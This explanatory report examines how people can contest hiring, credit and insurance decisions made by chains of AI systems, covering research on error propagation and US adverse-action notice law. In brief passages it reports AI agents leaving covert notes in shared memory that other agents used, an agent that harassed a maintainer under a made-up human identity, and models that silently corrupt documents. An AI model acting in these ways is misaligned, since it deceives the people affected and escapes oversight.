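# Challenging decisions made by chains of AI systems

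## Chains of AI systems and what it takes to challenge their decisions

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a policy or a benefit. In the simplest arrangement, one system takes in facts about a person and produces a score or a recommendation. Often, though, another AI system has first written up those facts, perhaps by summarising an interview or drafting a case note. The scoring system then works from that text rather than the original source.

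Two or more AI systems form a chain when the output of one is an input to the next and the last produces or shapes a decision about a person. The system that produces an output is upstream of the system that uses it, which is downstream. The deployer is the organisation that uses the result to decide, such as an employer or a bank. The developers are the companies that build or sell the systems. The affected person is the person the decision is about, who usually has no contract with any developer and may never have heard of one.

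The definition includes the word "shapes" because a human often signs the decision. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop on automated decisions in US government, describes a loan officer who receives a credit score of 580 for an applicant. If the rule allows loans only above 580, the officer has nothing left to decide, and the software has in effect refused the loan.

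### Three kinds of chain

Chains of AI systems belong to a wider group of arrangements that researchers have studied as "algorithmic supply chains". *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term for cases where several actors contribute to an AI technology and are connected by flows of data. For example, one company's sensors might feed a second company's analytics, which feed a third company's decision system. These supply chains also include cloud hosting and the collection of training data, whereas a chain in this report includes only the passing of content about a particular person from one system to the next. How much of that content's route anyone can reconstruct depends largely on who built the links.

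Sometimes one organisation builds and runs every stage of a pipeline. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied three language models in sequence: a planner, an executor and a critic. Errors in such pipelines pass unnoticed from one stage to the next. Structured handoffs markedly improved accuracy, and saved records made it possible to trace what each stage had done. An organisation that owns all the stages can adopt these measures on its own, but an outsider still has to persuade it to investigate.

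A second kind of chain is a product that combines several vendors' systems. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation provides the underlying model, another hosts it, and a client developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge. Each can generally see only the parts it manages. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. Every company in the chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. Contracts at least connect these companies, so someone with enough authority could follow the contracts from one company to the next.

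In the third kind, unplanned contact, nobody designed the link. One system leaves text in a record or on the web, and another later picks it up. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents left notes in an external memory service and in shared file storage. Agents working on other tasks found the notes, and the memory service became an improvised message board.

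The person affected can also be the link between two AI systems. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who has the right under national law not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot has stored the earlier conversation and uses it to fill in the questionnaire. Its draft leaves out the cancer itself but includes routine check-ups at a hospital and time away from work for health reasons. The insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The applicant is the only connection between the chatbot company and the insurer, and a challenge to the insurer would lead back to answers the applicant personally submitted.

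### The nurse example

The following case is invented, including its numbers.

1. A nurse applies for a job and says in a recorded interview that a licence was "renewed in 2021".
2. Vendor A's tool summarises the interview and writes that the licence "lapsed in 2021".
3. Vendor B's model reads that summary and nothing else. It gives the nurse 58 points out of 100, against a cut-off of 70.
4. The employer's agent, an AI system that can take actions as well as write text, sends a rejection.

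Vendor B's model would have given the nurse about 81 if the summary had contained the correct sentence. One wrong word therefore lowered the score by about 23 points and lost the nurse the job. Researchers have measured how often AI systems make and pass on errors, but the nurse only needs to know whether that happened in this case. The nurse has only the rejection, which need not mention a licence, a summary or Vendor A.

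### What contestability consists of

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn the grounds for a decision, dispute them before someone who can change the decision, and have errors corrected. A failure in any of these steps can stop the person from challenging the decision successfully.

The nurse must first know that the employer has made a decision and that AI systems contributed to it. The nurse must also know the grounds, which are that the licence entry lowered the score. The nurse then needs both the summary and the recording, because the mistake is visible only when the two are compared. The case must go to a reviewer with the power to change the result, which a support worker who can only read back the score lacks. Finally, the summary must be corrected as well as the decision. If "lapsed" stays in the file, running Vendor B's model again will probably produce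 another score of 58.

Published models of the process look similar up to a point. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), an overview of the field, sets out a procedure in which the person receives notice of the decision and of the right to contest it, then an explanation and a way to lodge a challenge, which starts a review. Telling people that they may object is a useful addition, since many would not think to try. But the procedure has no separate step for access to the source material, and that step is hard to do without when the decision comes from a chain of systems.

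### Roots in due process

The idea is much older than AI. Due process in US constitutional law requires government to use fair procedures before it deprives someone of a protected interest, and the core procedures are notice and a hearing. Landau and colleagues trace the requirement through Supreme Court cases. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Court called for notice "reasonably calculated" to tell people of a proceeding and let them object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare case, it held that the hearing must suit the capacities and circumstances of the people concerned.

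The Court lets the required procedure vary from case to case. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. They also consider the risk of a wrong decision and how much additional safeguards would reduce it. A chain of AI systems affects that risk because each added system is another place where a fact can change.

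Due process binds only governments, however. If the nurse works for a private company, the right to notice or reasons has to come from another source, usually a statute. Lawmakers began to write such statutes after banks adopted mainframe computers in the 1960s and gained an advantage over borrowers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gave US consumers access to their credit reports and rights over them. Duties to notify people of adverse decisions belong to the same tradition. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions.

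Having the right to challenge a decision is often easier than using it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a short account of the same workshop, lists the obstacles: opaque decision letters, claims of trade secrecy and the imbalance of resources between a citizen and a government. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after the agency automated its assessment of need.

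### How researchers define it, and why explanation falls short

Researchers broadly agree that contestability matters but disagree about how much it covers. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, the first of its kind to make contestability a core principle. The submissions differed over what contestability meant, but treated it as a protection for individuals, similar to an appeal against a human decision.

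Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, take a much wider view. For them, a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, including the design stage. Their framework, drawn from a literature review, has five system features, such as explanations and a way to request human review, and six development practices, such as outside oversight.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability narrowly, as providing information on which a person can base a demand to revoke a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the result, and their definition requires only the first. The nurse's statement that the licence is current might well be enough for a review, and the recording would be strong evidence for overturning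 the decision. The definition can cover a case like this one because Huang and Grote accept that an error can originate outside the model's internal logic. It is less helpful with what happens next, since information is of little value if nobody has to act on it.

Contestability also differs from recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a better result next time. Recourse is based on the assumption that the decision was right. For the nurse, the advice would be to renew the licence, which the nurse already did in 2021. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the opposite assumption and look for evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. Wrong facts about the person count as such evidence if correcting them would change the outcome. The nurse's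 case meets this condition because the move from 58 to 81 would change the outcome.

Much technical work has nevertheless concentrated on explaining models, in the hope that people who understand a decision can then challenge it. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, treat explanation as the foundation and contestability as what lets people act on their understanding. Nguyen, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss healthcare, where several specialised AI agents may work together on a decision about a patient's care. They argue that explanation alone is not enough there because it does not let the people involved in care challenge or correct the agents' outputs. They want systems with structured openings for human intervention and mechanisms for review, correction or override, and propose a framework in which people contest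 outputs according to their roles. Their position paper makes the case for a design requirement but leaves open how well such designs would work on a ward.

The nurse's case gives a further reason to agree with them. An accurate explanation of Vendor B's score could be that the model took off points for a lapsed licence. The nurse would spot the mistake at once if told this, but not if told only "insufficient credentials". Even after the more specific explanation, a reviewer who checks the score against the summary will find that the two agree.

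### What a chain adds to the problem of one opaque model

The nurse would still lose even if Vendor B's model were completely transparent. The model did what its developer built it to do, but its input was false, so an audit of that model alone could find no fault. Critics of automated decisions have long worried about a different problem, the single opaque model whose workings even its developers struggle to follow.

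Wrong data about individuals is an old problem, and a clerk's typing error could have done the same damage. KC and colleagues describe compositional harm, which is harder to catch because every step is lawful and a reviewer who examined any one of them would rightly find nothing wrong. The nurse's chain is easier to deal with because one step is plainly faulty. Anyone who played the recording and read the summary would notice the fault, but no one in the chain has an obvious reason to do both.

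The nurse is also badly placed to ask for it, because a rejection from an employer gives little reason to suspect a summarising tool from a company the nurse has never dealt with. The companies may also know little about each other. Cobbe and colleagues point out that actors in a supply chain can have limited understanding of others only one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon".

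Public material on AI agents rarely describes how an affected person can contest what an agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public items, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37 items, a way to recover from a wrong action in 2, and a way to contest one in 1. The sample favored items rich in technical detail and included only public material, so companies may have controls that they do not describe. The gap is still wide, and it fits the paper's warning that an operator can hold a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice and no way to get a correction.

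In a chain of several vendors, even the operator's record may be incomplete. Vendor A's tool summarized the interview, Vendor B's model scored the summary, and the employer has the score and the rejection. Finding the error requires comparing the recording with the summary, and showing that it mattered requires someone who can rerun Vendor B's model on the corrected sentence. Provenance, a record of where each piece of content came from, would help connect this evidence, but Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, found no standard mechanism for tracing or auditing across AI supply chains. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies probably keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that sometimes they don't know they have created a risk, or the risk appears only once the systems work together.

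Because the record is split up, each party can easily pass on the blame. Vendor A can say its summary was a draft for the customer to check. Vendor B can say its model scored the text it received, and the employer can say it relied on two specialist suppliers. All three replies could be true. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which a harmed person may go from one support channel to another without finding redress. In *From Stem to Stern*, Balayn, Alfrink and colleagues (2024) ask what and whom a person is contesting in such cases, and who has to respond.

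Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, go further and argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable. They drew up 20 conditions for this from published research and 27 expert interviews, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had turned down its code. The agent used a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. This is a serious warning about unplanned contact, where there may be no company to write to. It applies less well to the nurse, whose chain has three identifiable companies. Cobbe and colleagues have doubts about looking at one organisation at a time, but they accept that a single organisation can sometimes be the right one to hold to account. The nurse can start with the employer,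 whose name is on the rejection.

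## How errors and biases pass from one AI system to another

Researchers have tested the parts of a chain like the nurse's separately. Some have measured how AI tools change a text when they summarise or rewrite it. Others have given AI-written text to a second model and recorded whether its decision changed.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory work. Several experiments used real documents, such as care records and résumés, but they either simulated the decisions or did not measure any. None of the studies traces a case from one system's text, through another system's decision, to a real person who was harmed. Documenting such a case requires the original source, the AI-written text and the decision, but the affected person usually has only the decision. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the harm is rare.

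### Summaries that change a decision

The closest test of a chain comes from finance. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 300 sections of quarterly company filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. One model summarised each document to about 4% or 5% of its length. Two models from other companies judged whether the investment outlook was good, neutral or bad, first from the original and then from the summary. Their judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls.

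Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had them reread the originals. Rereading alone changed 7.0% of the judgements on filings and 5.7% of those on calls. Summarising therefore accounts for most of the changes. When someone disputes a decision, a different result on a second run may also be due to chance.

These rates probably overstate what would happen in hiring, because a summary of a short interview can keep much more of the original. But an earnings call, like the nurse's interview, is a record of people talking, and the models came from different companies, as they might in a real chain.

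In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested hiring directly, with synthetic applicants. They built 1,073 résumés from US government job descriptions and made eight versions of each, using names associated with different racial groups and genders. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth assessing how well the candidate suited the job.

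The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes did. In one pair, the same applicant for a chief executive's job had "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another. Two models then scored candidates out of 10, using summaries from the model whose fourth sentences varied most. The table shows how often two versions of the same candidate, differing only in name, fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6.

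| What the judging model saw | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The factual sentences evidently made the result more stable. With only the fourth sentence, no group did consistently better or worse, so an audit that compared average scores by race or gender would have found no consistent difference. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name sharply altered the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also altered it sharply. A candidate rejected because of such a change has been treated arbitrarily, and group statistics would not show it.

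### Invented facts and omissions

A summary can go wrong by adding something false or leaving something out. The best evidence from real files points to omission. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with only the person's gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions. Any consistent difference between the two sets of summaries had to come from the summarising model.

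Google's Gemma described men's health conditions more often and more directly than women's. For the same record, it wrote that a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that a woman had "subsequent health complications". It used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. On average, terms for physical health were only about 5% more common in men's summaries, but the gap was much larger in individual records like the one quoted. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, so whether a council's records had this problem could depend on which model it chose.

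Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities. Invented diagnoses were very rare, at least in summaries of short records. The search would not have caught a changed verb, such as "lapsed" for "renewed". Rickman argues that women could receive less care if summaries play down their needs, because councils allocate care by need, but the study did not measure care decisions.

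Models are more likely to damage a file when they work on it many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on editing tasks from 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not warn users about them. A case file that AI tools update over several months is more like this test than like a single summary.

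A downstream system that reads only a summary cannot use a fact the summary omits. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tested this with company filings. When a model decided from its own section-by-section notes instead of the filing, a disclosure that had previously influenced its decision no longer had a measurable effect. In another test, on 12 firms, a model processed a filing without the disclosure but received a running summary that mentioned it, and the disclosure still affected the score. The decision followed the summary even where the document differed, as also happened in the nurse's case.

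An omission can change a decision even if every remaining statement is true. Lee and colleagues found that facts giving context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in company filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When they restored the missing context to summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. Telling the summarising model to keep such context reduced the share of changed judgements on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%.

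Omissions of this kind are awkward to challenge because there may be no false statement to correct. For example, a summary could say that the nurse left a previous job after three months but omit that the ward had closed.

### Lost uncertainty

When an AI system rewrites text, it can also present a possibility as a fact. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rephrase sentences from radiology reports and scientific findings. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgements matched the average human view more closely than a typical person's did. Most models raised the certainty of a statement 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of radiology sentences sounded more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five.

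Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained words such as "suggests", so models would probably change certainty less often in ordinary documents. When models worked on the findings sections of whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of statements. Telling the models to preserve certainty helped only partly, and they still changed it in about 40% of the rewritten science sentences.

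Speech may be especially vulnerable, since people hedge informally when they talk. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries removed conversational hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones. If an interviewer had said that the nurse's licence "might have lapsed, I think", a summary could easily have stated that it had lapsed.

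In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a much longer chain by passing a 195-word news article through 100 steps. At each step, they asked the same model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts they tracked survived to the end. The city's name always survived, while hedges had a half-life of one step. No ordinary decision passes through 100 models, but most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

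In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. All ten drifted towards moderate confidence, so the overconfident texts became less certain, which differs from the general tendency Belem and colleagues found. The instructions may explain the difference, since one study asked for a faithful rewrite and the other for the important parts. Both studies found that tentative statements tend to gain certainty. This matters most to a person when the statement counts against them.

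A human official at the end of the chain might not notice the errors. Ghafouri and Ferrara had people read either original texts or versions that had been through 100 processing steps. The readers found the processed texts more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them.

### Preference for machine-written style

The downstream system can also introduce its own bias by favouring text written in a certain style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Models rewrote each résumé's opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own version with the human one and chose the stronger.

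After Xu and colleagues controlled for the quality of the writing, the larger models still preferred their own versions to the human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means a model chose its own version about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. The preference was weaker and less consistent when a model compared its own text with another model's.

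Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters, producing 414,000 evaluations. The scoring models broadly agreed on which writers they preferred, and gave the lowest marks to two small models that people can run free on a laptop. (The paper's account of the earlier experiment misreports the 67 to 82 point gap as the share of times that models chose their own text.)

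The effect shrank when the scoring model was also given the candidate's CV, with the most favoured writer's advantage falling from 0.45 points to 0.12 on a ten-point scale. In the worst pairing of writers, the choice of tool still pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates below weaker ones. The CVs and job advertisements were real, but Pagan and colleagues matched candidates to jobs they had not applied for.

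If Vendor A's tool summarises every applicant's interview, the summaries will share a style, so style need not put the nurse at a disadvantage. The risk arises when applicants' texts come from different tools, or when some people write their own. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the changes that most affected the results of automated screening in part of its tests, although the candidates' competence stayed the same.

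### How errors add up over several steps

Each step in a chain can look reliable while the chain as a whole makes many errors. Suppose that five systems in turn transcribe an interview, summarise it, extract the facts, score them and draft a decision. Each handles 98% of cases correctly. If the errors are independent, the share of cases with no error is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

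Of 1,000 applicants, about 96 would have at least one error in their case. A vendor that checked only its own step would find 20 of those cases.

However, the errors may not be independent and might cluster on certain people, such as those with unusual careers or accents that the transcription system handles badly. If all five systems failed on the same applicants, only 20 people would be affected, though each would have five errors. If no applicant had more than one error, 100 people would be affected. All these figures assume that each system's error rate stays at 2% inside the chain. A vendor may have measured that rate on clean text, and its system could do worse on text that an earlier system has distorted.

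*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 workshop where thirty experts warned that biases can spread or grow across workflows with several steps. This was their opinion, and the workshop took no measurements. Experiments suggest that the growth can be slower than it would be if each step acted independently. If each rewrite independently made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain, about 67% would be affected after five rewrites. Belem and colleagues found 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and with scientific findings most of the change came in the first rewrite. One likely reason is that once a rewrite has removed the "may" from a sentence, later rewrites cannot remove it again.

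How errors pass along a chain also depends on what each system reads. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) showed that small changes accumulate when models keep reworking their own output. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested handovers between AI agents with six models and found that most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Writing each new summary from the original record removed that loss. An employer could likewise give every system in its chain the full interview transcript.

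Far fewer than 96 applicants would receive a wrong decision, because many errors concern details that do not affect the score, and others concern people far from the cut-off. The nurse's error lowered the score by 23 points. The same drop would have taken an applicant with a correct score of 95 to 72, still above the pass mark of 70, and an applicant with a correct score of 60 would have failed anyway. If, for illustration, one affected case in ten ended in a different result, about ten of the 1,000 applicants would get the wrong decision. None of these studies measured that proportion in a working hiring system. Some of the ten would have benefited from the mistake and have no reason to complain.

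### Errors that several systems share

A second model can be used to check the first, but this works less well if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose Vendor A's tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 summaries, and another model compares each summary with the recording. If the checker misses 2% of the errors at random, fewer than one will get through on average. If it shares the weakness that caused half of the errors, ten will get through.

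Vendors often build their products on a base model, a general-purpose model that another company has trained. Two products with different names may therefore share a base model and its faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, so their mistakes were far from random. This figure doesn't measure how often a model checking another's work would miss an error, because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

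When two closely related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The rate was above 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An employer therefore cannot tell from brand names whether two systems will make the same errors. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

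Employers whose AI models make similar judgements can all reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom every model was right to rank low, so not all of the difference is due to error.

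Adding more models does not necessarily reduce errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

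A shared base model is only one possible cause of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the two tended to make mistakes in the same places. Similar training data could explain this, but so could unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human markers, and the study could not separate these causes.

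In the résumé experiments by Xu and colleagues, voting reduced GPT-4o's bias towards its own summaries from 82 points to 30. The researchers combined it with two small models, which helped because they had little preference for their own writing. To find out whether a proposed checker shares a fault with the system it checks, an employer would have to test both on cases where the right answer is already known.

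## Adverse-action notices in US federal law

Two federal statutes from the 1970s determine much of what a person learns after a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and gives refused borrowers a right to reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs companies that compile reports about people, and the lenders, employers and insurers that use those reports. Each Act requires an adverse-action notice, which tells people that an organisation has refused them or given them worse terms. A refused borrower may have rights under both. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit and not jobs, so the nurse can look only to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and whether that Act applies depends on an unsettled question about AI vendors.

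### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on how to apply it.

The duty to notify falls on the creditor, usually the lender. Lenders remain responsible for notices even when a third party supplies the underwriting model, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a summary of the Bureau's 2022 guidance.

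A lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, the notice must state the refusal, the lender's name and address, and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance with the Act. The lender must also either list its reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Applicants then have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

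The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones behind the refusal. A lender cannot say only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, though the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

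However, the commentary states that a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The creditor also does not have to state the figure it used.

### Where the information came from

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice when an adverse decision is based even partly on a consumer report. A consumer report is information about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. These agencies are businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate such information to supply reports to others. They include credit bureaus and many companies that run background checks on job applicants.

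A lender that refuses credit because of a consumer report must give the applicant the name, address and telephone number of the agency that supplied the report, and explain that the agency did not make the decision. It must also tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors with the agency. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score, its date, the range of possible scores, who supplied it and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four.

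Lenders often feed credit scores into their own models, so these rules already give borrowers notice about one kind of chain. The borrower learns who ran the upstream system, what it produced and where to get the data behind it. But Congress designed these rights for reporting agencies, and the rights do not obviously cover an AI tool that summarises a payslip or an interview.

An employer that uses a consumer report has to involve the applicant earlier:

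1. Before obtaining the report, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a separate document and get written permission.
2. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a written description of the applicant's rights. Lawyers call this the pre-adverse-action step.
3. After the rejection, the employer must send a notice that names the agency and explains the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors.

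The copy that comes before the rejection is especially useful for catching mistakes because the job may still be open. The Act does not say how long the employer must then wait. It also does not require the employer to give reasons, so an applicant may have to work out which part of the report led to the rejection.

A lesser-known provision applies when a lender refuses consumer credit, or charges more for it, wholly or partly because of information from "a person other than a consumer reporting agency". When the lender announces the decision, it must tell the consumer that they have a right to ask about this information. If the consumer asks in writing within 60 days, the lender must "disclose the nature of the information to the consumer" within a reasonable time. The provision does not expressly require the lender to name the source or provide a copy, and it does not define how much detail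 "nature" requires. Since it covers only credit, the nurse could not use it.

An applicant's rights can therefore depend on where the lender got a fact. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a lender that refuses credit after looking at an applicant's rental history. If a reporting agency supplied the history, the lender must identify the agency, and the applicant can get a copy. If a landlord supplied it directly, the applicant can ask only about the nature of the information. If the applicant uploaded the rent records and an AI tool misread them, the lender could argue that neither right applies.

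### The Bureau's guidance on complex algorithms

A lender that uses a complex model may struggle to tell which factors lowered a score. The Bureau addressed this problem in two circulars, which are guidance documents for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, the Bureau reminded lenders that they must explain refusals even when they use advanced algorithms (CU Times, 2022).

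In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) explained that lenders could not tick a reason on the checklist of common reasons in its sample notices unless it accurately and specifically identified their real reason. If an algorithm refused people because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB explained that it now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement and did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026. The Bureau's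 page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now has only the title and a note that the content is archived.

The withdrawal removed the Bureau's interpretation but not the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from Regulation B and its commentary. In the withdrawal notice, the Bureau made no specific criticism of the two circulars on algorithms. It did criticise a 2023 opinion on requests for account information, and it asserted that many of the withdrawn documents conflicted with the statutes. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* therefore goes a little too far in saying that the notice did not question the content of any of the documents.

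Lenders may still feel less pressure to comply. The CFPB announced it did not intend to prioritise enforcement against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Senate Democrats forced votes on the Bureau's rollbacks in May 2026, but the Senate rejected their motions, according to Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026). The Bureau has also made its past work harder to find. Ncontracts, a compliance company, reports that from May 2026 the Bureau removed thousands of pages from its website, including 35 reports on its examiners' findings at financial companies.

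The trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. The circular reportedly told lenders that complex or "uninterpretable" models did not excuse them from giving specific, accurate reasons. However, in early December 2026, neither the CFPB's *Recent updates* page nor its newsroom page listed such a circular.

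Those pages may leave out circulars, so the absence of Circular 2026-03 does not prove that it doesn't exist. But a new circular would be surprising given the Bureau's policy of avoiding guidance, especially since the documents it withdrew in 2025 included the one that had set up the system of circulars. Liput's description also closely resembles the 2022 circular, which has been withdrawn. Borrowers and lenders should not rely on Circular 2026-03 until the Bureau confirms it. Ignoring it would make little difference to them because the duties Liput describes are already in Regulation B.

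### The 2026 amendments to Regulation B

The CFPB's final rule (2026), issued in April and effective from 21 July, changed Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can serve disadvantaged groups. It did not change the notice requirements. Lenders must still respond within 30 days and give specific principal reasons, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted.

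The change to the rules on disparate impact could still affect people refused credit by a chain of AI systems. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the new rule removed this "effects test" from Regulation B, where it had appeared since 1977. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact.

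Suppose an AI tool that summarises loan documents tends to understate irregular earnings, and such earnings are more common in one ethnic group. Each refused borrower would still receive a notice giving income as a reason, but Regulation B would no longer support a claim that the tool's unequal effect was unlawful in itself. In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations ask a court to overturn the rule that made this change.

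### An accurate reason with a false fact behind it

A lender can satisfy the notice rules while an upstream error stays hidden. For example, a borrower who has worked for the same employer for four years uploads payslips with a loan application. An AI tool reads them and writes "employed for four months". Another company's model scores the application from that note, and the lender refuses the loan. Its notice gives "length of employment" as the principal reason.

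That reason is accurate, because length of employment lowered the score. But the borrower cannot tell that the lender had the wrong figure and may conclude that the lender wants five years in the same job. Under the official commentary, the lender does not have to say that the period was too short. Regulation B also does not require it to state the "four months" figure, which would reveal the mistake.

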